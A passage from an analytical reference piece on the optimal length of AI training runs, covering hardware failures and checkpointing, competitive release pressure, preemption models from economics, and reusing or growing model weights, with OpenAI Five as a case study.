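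The data also left out some long runs. Epoch AI's later list puts OpenAI Five at 296 days, or 9.7 months, which also exceeds the 9.1-month limit. The critique's own rule of thumb, that few runs before 2030 would last much more than six months, has proved less accurate than the formula. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, estimates about 215 days, or seven months, of pretraining for its 40-billion-parameter model.

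The finding about behaviour is stronger, but some of the checks were almost certain to come out as they did. Compute per dollar is chip quality multiplied by run length, and run lengths in the data differ by factors of thousands while chip quality differs far less, so longer runs were bound to look like better value. At the 2022 rates, a five-day run charged with the full price of its chips gets about 3 per cent of the compute that the same money could have bought. But no team buys a cluster for five days' work. A team with a small job runs it on a cluster that it will use again, and under the formula the best choice for a small job of fixed size is to start at once.

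The check within each year was unlikely to reveal a trade-off. If one run lasts a month, another lasts three, and both finish on the same day, the longer one started two months earlier, when chips were about 5 per cent worse value. That difference would be too small to detect among runs whose chips were, on average, half as good as the best on sale.

The age of the chips does show that most developers were not buying the best chips on the day they started. It doesn't show that they were wasting money, because the twofold penalty applies only to new purchases, not to old chips a laboratory already owns. A laboratory that never buys new chips also has less reason to wait, because only software improves while it delays. If software improves threefold a year, its best run length is 10.9 months, rather than the 8.0 months calculated for new chips.

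The critique also found that runs of more than 10^20 FLOP used chips three years old on average, but this doesn't show that frontier developers use old chips. A single H100 can do 10^20 FLOP in about three days, and GPT-4 used some 200,000 times as much. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, on what Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, call the latest generation of Nvidia hardware. The testimony of EleutherAI's members is good evidence that researchers outside the largest companies don't do the calculation, but it is a poor guide to OpenAI's planning, and the largest companies declined to say whether they do it.

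### Can a limit hold if nobody calculates it?

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's chief executive, later replied to the critique and largely accepted its account of how developers choose run lengths. As Sevilla understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the drawbacks of releasing later. Sevilla still considered the original argument "a compelling upper bound" and expected a limit of about a year to be "roughly binding" while chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

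An upper bound on run length only has to be longer than the runs developers choose, whatever their reasons, while a binding limit stops them from training for longer.

Sevilla and colleagues argued that the limit on run length holds even if no developer calculates it, because rivals overtake anyone who exceeds it. This pressure affects only developers who mind being overtaken. Salamandra's developers were not trying to outdo OpenAI, so they lost little by training for seven months. The penalty also has to be large enough to notice, which makes "about a year" a soft limit. If the best length is eight months, a two-year run loses 59 per cent of the possible compute, but a 12-month run loses only 9 per cent, much less than the gaps between rivals' budgets.

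There is little sign yet that the model's limit on run length constrains developers. In 2023 and early 2024, when chips were improving slowly, the formula allowed runs of more than ten months, but frontier runs stayed at about three. Sevilla projects that runs will reach nine months only by the end of the decade, starting from 90 days and lengthening by about 30 per cent a year.

The upper bound also holds only if the many practical matters that the formula leaves out make runs shorter on balance. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that broken hardware, errors and bugs all shorten the best run, but records that developers have published since suggest that some of these problems lengthen it.

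### Failures from OPT to 2026

Chips normally train in step, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's current state, so that after a failure they can replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since.

The training of OPT-175B was badly disrupted. Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months, and that the team took over 100 machines out of service. The loss, which measures the model's error, also sometimes shot up, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights. At one point they tried a different optimizer, but progress stalled and they changed back.

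Meta published a 114-page logbook of its training run. Lockwood calculates in *OPT-175B* that the chips needed about 33 days to do the work at their best speed, but the run took 56 days by one account and 63 by another, so 52 to 59 per cent of the time was productive. This estimate is probably a little low, since the chips didn't always reach their best speed. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, puts the time lost at 56 per cent, which would leave only 44 per cent productive.

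A little over two years later, Meta did far better with far more chips. The same survey counts 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining, but software handled nearly all of them. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, the team kept productive time above 90 per cent, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

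The table compares these runs with more recent ones. Two come from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its counts include deliberate restarts to change code or data. The last run comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the start-up Reflection AI. The fifth column is the chips' total running time divided by the number of interruptions.

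| Run | Chips | Period | Interruptions | Chip-years per interruption | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 2 months | At least 105 | 1.6 or less | 52–59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | 5.2 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 3 months | 175 | 14 | Up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 1 month | 125 | 6 | Somewhat lower |
| Beam | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 | 3.6 | 77% |

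Good reliability is evidently possible, but a new team can't count on it. Beam's cluster spent 1.7 of the 21.9 days on other work, and failures account for most of the remaining lost time. After a typical failure, training took 9.7 minutes to restart, and the chips took another 50 minutes to return to 95 per cent of their normal speed. The run crashed again before recovering in 19 cases. Reflection AI relaunched the run with all the fixes it had collected for the last fifth of the training steps, and productive time rose from 73 to 92 per cent. At 92 per cent throughout, the run would have taken about 18 days.

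### Do failures make large clusters pointless?

Checkpoints themselves cost time, so engineers have to choose how often to save. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives the calculation. If saving takes c seconds, the engineers save every t seconds, and the cluster fails on average every M seconds, then

share of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work repeated after a failure, which comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest at t = √(2cM). For Llama 3.1, where a save takes about 2.4 seconds (c) and failures come about three hours apart (M), saving every four minutes is best and the loss is 2.1 per cent. Epoch AI calculates that, at the same saving speed, failures would become critical only at around 70 million chips.

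The formula has no term for the time a cluster stands idle while the job restarts, which is the main loss on very large clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training was productive 95 to 97 per cent of the time on about 32,000 chips. On 100,000 chips, a failure occurred every 18 minutes and a restart took up to ten, which left eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 per cent.

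The number of failures also seems to have grown faster than the cluster. The smaller job had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. If each server holds eight chips, a 100,000-chip cluster would have a failure every 50 minutes at that rate, not every 18.

When only 44 per cent of time is productive, tripling the cluster does little good. A job that takes 90 days on 32,000 chips would take 63 days on 100,000 and use more than twice as many chip-hours. Meta's remedy is to restart only the group of chips that contains the fault while the others carry on. This cuts the stoppage to about three minutes and raises productive time to 80 per cent, so the same job would take 35 days on the larger cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* goes further by using independent groups of chips. In its simulations, a cluster split into M groups loses about as much time as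 an undivided cluster with one Mth of the chips.

### Which way each cost pushes

Losing the same share of time in every run, such as 10 per cent, does not change the best run length, and neither does constant utilisation. Lost time does make a job of fixed size take longer, which is why OPT's 33 days of work took two months.

Losses that grow with the size of the cluster favour fewer chips and longer runs. This effect is the largest in the published figures, and it weakens as methods like Meta's spread.

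Time lost at the start also lengthens the run. Suppose that a developer needs d years after the chips arrive to find the bugs and get the run going properly. The compute by the deadline is then

F(S) = H(S) × (T − S − d)

and the derivation from the simple case gives T − S = 1/g + d. The productive part of the run stays the same and the calendar time grows by exactly d. A slow start has a similar effect. ByteDance's engineers kept tuning their code during training, and by the end the chips were doing useful work 1.25 times as fast as at the beginning for one model and 1.58 times for the other. If the tuned code also serves the next run, the effect is smaller.

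New clusters have more of these early problems. Salamandra's developers trained on a machine that had not yet gone into regular service, and report that this made faulty chips more likely. Wan and colleagues add that the tools for diagnosing faults lag behind each new generation of chips. A developer that waits for new chips therefore gets less than their specified performance at first, which is a reason to start earlier on old ones. This may also partly explain why the runs in the 2023 test used such old chips.

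Problems that build up over time shorten the run. Wan and colleagues saw more failures late in both runs, and attribute them partly to new code and partly to wear on the cluster from prolonged training. Beam's failures became less frequent over time because the team's fixes outweighed any wear.

The risk of losing a whole run also leads developers to choose shorter ones. Checkpoints make such a loss unlikely when a chip breaks, but some faults make a chip give wrong answers while it keeps running. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. If a developer discovers such damage too late, the checkpoints saved before the discovery may be corrupted as well.

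Let h be the continuous yearly rate at which runs become worthless. A run of length L survives with probability e^(−hL), and the best length falls from 1/g to 1/(g + h). With chips and software improving at current rates and a one-in-four chance per year that a run becomes worthless, the best length falls from 8.0 months to 6.7. The one-in-four chance is invented and probably high for an experienced team. If the developer also loses a month at the start, the best length is 7.7 months, close to the original 8.0.

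## How does competition shorten training runs?

Competition may explain why frontier runs last about three months when the formula allows roughly eight. Failures and slow starts don't explain the gap. In the fixed-deadline model, a developer knows its release date and chooses when to start. Once a run is under way, the developer has to choose when to stop, while its model improves every day and rivals keep releasing theirs.

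### Training against a moving frontier

The calculation that follows is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. A developer fixes its cluster and method on the first day, so a run of L years yields c × L of effective compute, where c is what the cluster delivers in a year. The model's capability rises with the logarithm of its effective compute. Meanwhile, the best rival model on the market has effective compute E₀ on the first day, and this grows at rate G. The developer's lead at release is the difference between the two logarithms:

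lead = ln(c × L) − ln(E₀ × e^(GL)) = ln(c / E₀) + ln L − GL

The term ln(c / E₀) compares the developer's resources with its rivals'. It affects whether the developer is ahead at all, but it is the same for every run length. The rest changes at a rate of 1/L − G, so the lead is greatest when

L = 1/G

This resembles the earlier result, but G is larger than g because it includes growth in rivals' budgets as well as better chips and methods. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software improves threefold a year, rivals' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so G = ln 15 = 2.71 and the best run lasts 0.37 years, or 4.4 months.

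If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it rises by 25 per cent a month. Extending a two-month training run by a month increases its compute by 50 per cent, and extending a four-month run by a month increases it by 25 per cent. Beyond five months, each extra month adds a smaller percentage to the developer's model than to its rivals'.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for part of the fivefold growth in compute. If all developers settled on a steady run length, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, G would be 2.37, and the best run would last 5.1 months.

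The table's last column shows how much sooner rivals would catch up with the model than if the run had lasted the optimal 4.4 months.

| Run length | Effective compute relative to the frontier, as a share of the best | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 49% | 96 days |
| 2 months | 78% | 33 days |
| 3 months | 94% | 9 days |
| 4.4 months | 100% | none |
| 6 months | 95% | 7 days |
| 8 months | 81% | 29 days |
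| 12 months | 49% | 96 days |

Against a frontier that grows 15-fold a year, a three-month run loses a developer very little, but a 12-month run loses half. The 12-month run lost 9 per cent when the only concern was compute per dollar and the best length was eight months.

### The cost of delay

A later release also costs a developer sales and attention, whatever the size of its lead. Let d be the cost of a year's delay, measured in the same logarithmic units as the lead. The developer then maximises ln L − GL − dL, and the best run length is

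L = 1/(G + d)

If a developer would accept 10 per cent less effective compute to release a model a month earlier, then d = −12 × ln 0.9 = 1.26, and the best run length falls from 4.4 months to 3.0. That matches the largest known runs, but the match isn't evidence for the formula, because a suitable d can give any length below 4.4 months.

A developer that trains one model after another gives an independent estimate of d. Suppose that it starts each run when the last one ends, with up-to-date chips and methods. Each model then has to stay on the market for L years until the next is ready, and its lead shrinks by GL in that time. On average, the lead is GL/2 smaller than it was on release day. This is the same as a delay cost of d = G/2, so

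L = 2/(3G)

which is 3.0 months if G is 2.71 and 3.4 months if it is 2.37. A developer that wants the best average position over the years, not the best launch, should therefore train for about three months, even if it puts no other value on being early.

Time spent on testing or official approval after the run doesn't change the best run length. A review of v years turns the lead into ln L − G(L + v), and the L that maximizes this doesn't depend on v. The review still shortens the lead by v years. Such reviews now affect release dates. In July 2026, Platformer's newsletter column *OpenAI's big launch* said that the only important question about a new language model lately was whether it had the Trump administration's permission.

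### How well do the assumptions hold?

The logarithm fits the evidence fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A logarithm produces a straight line when effective compute grows exponentially. But models without the newer reasoning techniques improved by only 6 points a year, so the slope can change.

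If the developer cares about how long its model stays ahead, replacing the logarithm with any other measure of capability that rises with effective compute doesn't change the best run length, because rivals catch up on the day their effective compute matches the model's.

The assumed growth rate is less well supported. The fivefold trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which aren't always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is at most 1.55-fold growth a year. OpenAI's total stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

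| Growth of rivals' compute per year | Software progress per year | Best single run, 1/G | Best run in a continuous series, 2/(3G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 4.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 5.1 months | 3.4 months |
| 5 times | 1.6 times | 5.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 2.2 times | 3 times | 6.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.55 times | 3 times | 7.8 months | 5.2 months |

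The table omits Ho's tenfold figure for software progress because that figure includes rivals' post-training gains, which the developer can roughly match once pretraining ends.

A developer that adds chips during the run can train for longer. If its cluster's speed grows at rate h, the best length becomes (1/h) × ln(G/(G − h)). If that speed grows 3.6-fold a year, as its rivals' does, h is 1.27 and the best run lasts 7.3 months instead of 5.1. The cluster would have to more than double during the run, and the developer would still be using the method it chose on the first day.

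The illustration also treats the frontier as a smooth curve, although the frontier moves only when somebody releases a model. The smooth curve was a poor approximation in 2023 but is a better one now.

### How often do developers release models?

Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

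| Period | Flagship releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| March–December 2023 | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
| January–June 2026 | 23 | 8 days |

When rival flagships come out eight days apart, a developer that delays a release by a month can expect about four of them during that month. Each company released a flagship about every eight weeks on average. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days after that. Much of the drop comes from having several product lines. Anthropic's Opus models still came out about two months apart, on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September.

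The time between releases doesn't show how long a training run lasts. If runs last three months and a company releases a flagship every two months, its runs must overlap or its models must share work. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told reporters it had been building the model "for many months" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

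More releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. At 14 index points a year, a month's delay amounts to about 1.2 points. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for a single model's score is often wider than that, such as 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3. Few customers could detect a lead of a few weeks in general capability, so the harm from a short delay probably comes mostly from losing attention or falling behind in a particular skill such as coding.

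Customers switch models quickly. In data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, AI models have a half-life of six weeks and most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old (Cawley 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). A late release is therefore expensive if customers leave for a rival. If they mostly move to the same company's next model, the half-life is weak evidence about the cost of delay. The headline figures don't distinguish between these two cases.

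In the first week of September 2026, four companies released AI models within three days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Astra scored 61 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points below the two-day-old Fable 5.1 and also below Meta's day-old model. It did better on coding, where it matched the score of Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 at less than half the cost, according to Willison (2026).

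Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, but he partly attributed that week's rush of releases to the end of the summer holidays. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC report, also quotes Zhen Lu, head of the start-up Runpod, on "model fatigue" among customers. If customers stop following each new release, developers gain less by releasing a few weeks early and have more reason to keep training.

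### What do developers weigh?

Sevilla thinks developers weigh the attention and market share they would lose by releasing a model later. They presumably make only a rough estimate of the combined loss. The clearest example is from OpenAI in 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and was probably the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods that had made a smaller model competitive. For example, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5, or starting a still larger run of several months, would have taken more time or more experiments than OpenAI could manage while Anthropic was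 beating it at coding.

According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, OpenAI could also have waited a year and built a much larger model. At the two faster rates in the illustrative table above, rivals' effective compute grows 11- to 15-fold in a year, so a model with ten times the compute would have lost ground by arriving a year later. At the slowest rate, it would have gained ground. Both accounts of OpenAI's reasoning are plausible reconstructions by outside analysts, not statements from the company.

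The release of GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence that competition shortens training runs than it first appears. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google released a stronger model. GPT-5.2 followed within days. But Kahn reports that customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for the date. The news report *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* repeats a claim that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. If so, competition shortened the final polishing, but there is no sign that it shortened pretraining.

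### What else could the cluster be doing?

A run also competes with other work for chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, serving users takes 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute, so the run would have left about 6 per cent for experiments.

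Much of a company's software progress comes from experiments. Denain and Wu explain that companies at the frontier have to test many plausible ideas, while those behind can copy what worked. Developers also use experiments to test algorithms for a large run, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to the run.

This lost work can be added to the illustration as another penalty for delay, w, so that L = 1/(G + d + w). In the extreme case, a company's own software progress stops completely during the run. If the next model also counts as much as this one, w is 1.10 at threefold progress a year. With G at 2.37 and no other penalty for delay, the best run length falls from 5.1 months to 3.5. The true effect must be smaller, because a company also learns from its rivals' methods and doesn't normally stop all its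 experiments.

The calculation holds cluster size fixed, so a longer run uses more chip-hours. If the developer runs the same job on half the chips for twice as long, the experiments lose the same number of chip-hours. Competing uses of the chips therefore limit how much compute a run gets. By themselves, they don't favour a short run on many chips over a long run on few, but a moving frontier does.

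### Why rivals don't wait

Economists have studied the same conflict since the 1980s. In Pindyck's factory example, a firm facing uncertainty gains by waiting, but it has no rival. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can each adopt a new technology once. Each has a reason to wait because adoption gets cheaper with time, but also a reason to go first because the first to adopt earns a monopoly profit until the other follows.

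*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) gives numbers for working out an example. Neither firm earns anything before it adopts. A lone adopter earns 0.03 a year, and each firm earns 0.012 a year once both have adopted. Adoption costs 1 today, the cost falls at a rate of 8 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 2 per cent.

A firm that was certain to go first would wait 15 years, until the cost of adoption had fallen to 0.30, and its rival would follow in year 26 or 27. But if the rival knew of this plan, it would adopt just before year 15, so the first firm would want to move earlier. The firms keep undercutting each other until going first is worth no more than going second, which happens after 7.2 years, when adoption still costs 0.56. Both firms end up with a value of 0.28, whereas the leader would have had 0.36 if it had been certain to go first.

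In this theory, releasing a model is like adopting a technology. Each further month of training improves the product, just as each year of waiting makes the technology cheaper, but a developer that fears a rival's release gives up that benefit by releasing earlier. However, the same fear also makes developers start sooner, and a developer that starts and releases two months earlier has a run of the same length. So the theory predicts early releases more firmly than short runs. Frenkel's two groups, for instance, competed only through their starting dates.

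Competing firms may also choose to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms can adopt late, at the same time, if the gain from going first is small enough. In a second example from Steg, each firm earns 0.006 a year before anyone adopts, and a lone adopter earns only 0.022. Both firms can then wait 35 years and get 0.419 each. A firm that adopted first, at the best moment to do so, would get 0.410, so neither does. With the same numbers, a race that ends in year 13 is also possible, and it leaves each firm with only 0.35.

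Competition can either speed up or delay investment when returns are uncertain. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) studies two firms that can invest in rival research projects when both the success of the research and the value of the patent are uncertain. Depending on the model's parameters, one firm may invest strictly earlier than the other, as competition reduces the value of waiting, or both may wait longer than a single firm would because each fears starting a patent race. Expecting a better technology also encourages delay. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) shows that a firm hoping for a breakthrough demands a higher return before it commits to what is already available.

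The gain from going first in AI looks small, because releasing a model doesn't exclude rivals the way a patent does. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that a tiny head start can make rivals give up, but only if they can't leapfrog the leader. AI companies keep overtaking one another. By this reasoning they should be willing to wait, yet they release a flagship model every few weeks.

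The likely reason is that a release can be reversed. A developer that releases a model too early can replace it two months later, so it gives up little by not waiting, whereas a firm that adopts too early in Fudenberg and Tirole's model is stuck with the high cost it paid. A training run is harder to reverse than a release, because a developer can't recover the chip-hours it has used. Uncertainty is thus a better reason to delay a very large run than to delay releasing a model that already exists.

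### What can make runs longer?

Some developers may care more about training the largest possible model than about finishing early. Such a model can be useful even if it sells badly, because its outputs can be used to train smaller models. A developer that trains a model for internal use loses much less from delay, because it has no launch to miss. It still has a reason to end the run eventually, because chips and methods keep improving.

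The commercial record of very large models is less encouraging. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API less than five months after launch. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. As far as anyone has disclosed, neither model's training run was especially long.

A comfortable lead makes runs longer only if the developer stops trying to increase it. In the illustration, a lead changes ln(c / E₀) but not the best length, which stays at 1/G. A company that felt safe could ignore rivals' budgets and return to the fixed-budget limit of about eight months. It could instead use its lead to delay release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected companies access to its first Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. It released a version with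 safeguards for general use in June.

An agreed slowdown would lower G directly. If rivals' effective compute grew at half the rate, the best run length in the illustration would double from 4.4 months to 8.9. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that the frontier looked almost paused, although the companies had no formal agreement. Two weeks later, four of them released models within three days.

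In September, Dario Amodei argued for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development so that safety research can catch up, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, where 1 is the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits.

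Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Two firms that start level with safety do better by keeping pace with it than by both racing if the effective yearly risk from racing exceeds

(1 − g) × (α − β)

This is the extra profit growth the firms would give up by slowing down. If safety advances at half the top speed and joint racing raises profits by 20 per cent a year, the threshold is a risk of 10 per cent a year. Firms may still race above this threshold, because each gains by getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race at low risk and always pace at high risk. At intermediate risk either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

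Whether firms slow down depends on how quickly they can observe each other, as well as on risk. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, firms can stop for good, and each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If they found out too slowly, they might never stop, because neither could count on the other to respond in time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* adds a lag between what a firm has built internally and what its rival can observe. A longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Long training runs create this lag. If a slowdown agreement led developers to train for nine months instead of three, their rivals would wait longer to see the results, unless the agreement also let them monitor runs in progress.

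## Can a model be updated during training instead of replaced?

The limit of roughly a year assumes that a developer keeps the training method it chose on the first day. If it could bring each new method into the run as soon as researchers found one, starting early would cost much less. Suppose that the day's work always counts at the efficiency of the best method known that day. On a fixed budget, the effective compute by the deadline is then

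E(S) = H(S) × ∫ₛᵀ A(t) dt

As before, H(S) is the price-performance of chips bought at the start and A(t) is the gain from software, which now keeps growing during the run. Delaying the start loses some work at the efficiency of that moment, A(S), but improves the chips for all the work that follows. The two effects balance when

L = (1/g_S) × ln(1 + g_S/g_H)

If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and software threefold, the best run lasts 14.4 months when the method can be updated during training, compared with 8.0 months when it is fixed. If the budget also grows 3.5-fold a year and the developer can add chips during the run, the best length is still 14.4 months, but a run that started years too early would lose only about 4 per cent of the possible effective compute. A developer that could update its runs freely would therefore have almost no limit on their length.

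The calculation assumes that work done with an old method keeps its full value after the switch to a new one. OpenAI tested something close to this in 2019.

### OpenAI Five and its rerun

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a run that began on 30 June 2018 and ended on 22 April 2019, nine days after the system beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

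During those ten months the team improved the network and the training process, gave the system control of more parts of the game, and had to keep up with new versions of the game. Changes like these usually mean starting again, because the old weights no longer fit. The team instead adapted the weights to each change and continued training, a procedure it called surgery. It did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks. It moved to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against OG, too late to train a new model from scratch.

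After the match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final network architecture and game version from the start.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Calendar length | 296 days | 55 days |
| Training compute | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP by the OG match | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

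The paper's main text gives 12 June as Rerun's end date, but only the July date in its appendix fits the stated length of two months. The compute figures count only the chips that adjusted the weights, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost. Most of the rest was spent on running the games.

Rerun needed about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI Five did and ended up much stronger. It was also still improving when the team stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off. By the standard of the fixed-deadline model, OpenAI Five ran for too long even though its developers kept updating it. A rival with the final training recipe could have started ten months later and overtaken it within two months.

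But nobody had the final recipe in 2018. Berner and colleagues learned it from the long run, including when to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They estimate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they concede they would have made fewer changes in that case. The long run also gave them a strong agent to experiment on at all times, which they needed because some features of the game matter only to skilled players.

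Retraining from scratch also caused a problem with one item in the game, the Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, so opponents can pick it up. OpenAI Five coped with the item because the team added it late. In the rerun, where it was available from the start, the agents could get worse as they began to use it. Banning the item solved the problem.

Continuing the old run was therefore useful for discovering a method but a poor way to get the most out of it. This is one comparison on one game, with a network of 159 million parameters, so the fivefold difference in compute doesn't transfer to language models. Part of that difference also reflects failed experiments and months of training on outdated versions of the game, which have no close equivalent in pretraining on text.

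### Fitting old weights into a new model

Surgery relied on a way to enlarge a network without initially changing its behavior. When a developer adds units to a layer, the weights leading into the new units start at random values and the weights leading out of them start at zero. The new units therefore have no effect on the next layer until training adjusts the outgoing weights to reduce the error.

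The trick didn't work on the core of OpenAI Five, because that layer fed its output back into itself and the new units couldn't be isolated. The team doubled the layer, taking the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, and gave the new weights random values small enough not to reduce the agent's skill. It phased in new actions by raising the share of practice games that included them from none to all. After each surgery, it set the learning rate to zero for several hours so the optimizer's running statistics could adjust to the network's new shape.

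Removing parts of the network was harder than adding them, so it accumulated leftovers, including 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment. A team member found by accident that setting them all to zero produced an agent that won about 55 per cent of its games against the unmodified one, an improvement that months of training had not achieved.

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, later studied the same problem in language models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, training some from scratch and some from the weights of a smaller model. Their method shrinks the old weights to 40 per cent of their size, fills the new positions with zeros, and adds a little random noise to all the weights. The grown model is worse than the smaller one at first, but it recovers within a few steps and then beats models grown by a method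 that preserves the smaller model's behaviour.

Growing a model loses its advantage over training from scratch if the model grows too much. Mallik and colleagues found that doubling was the most reliable choice. The gains were largest for training budgets below 20 tokens per parameter and shrank as the budget increased. The researchers note that developers of large models have rarely adopted the technique.

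Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the value of further training depends on the training a model has already had. From more than 450 runs, they fitted

loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

Here D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and the other symbols are constants. (A and E are not the quantities in the run-length formulas.) A longer first stage gives the second a better starting point, through the factor D₁^(−α₁). But it brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each doubling of the second stage reduces the loss by less. When Liew and Kato doubled the size of a model with 500 million parameters, it did better than a model trained from scratch for short second stages and worse for long ones. They counted only second-stage tokens, so the grown model did worse in the long runs even though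 its first-stage training was left out of the count.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, are more optimistic. They took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from twelve points in its training, doubled each to 6 billion parameters, and trained each with the same extra 3 × 10^20 FLOP. A model trained from scratch on the extra compute alone averaged 39 per cent accuracy on a set of benchmarks. The copy with the least earlier training averaged 42 per cent, and one with almost the most averaged 49 per cent. In a larger test, they grew a model in two steps from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters over a trillion tokens. It scored 6 points higher than a model trained from scratch with the same extra compute.

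The two results are probably compatible. The extra compute in Wang and colleagues' smaller test amounts to about 50 tokens per active parameter, while Liew and Kato's models were trained on at least 200 or so in total, which gives a fresh model more time to catch up. When Wang and colleagues also counted the earlier compute, growing a model worked about as well as training the large one from the start, unless they grew it very late. Reusing old weights therefore saves compute for a developer that already has them, but that isn't a reason to start a run early.

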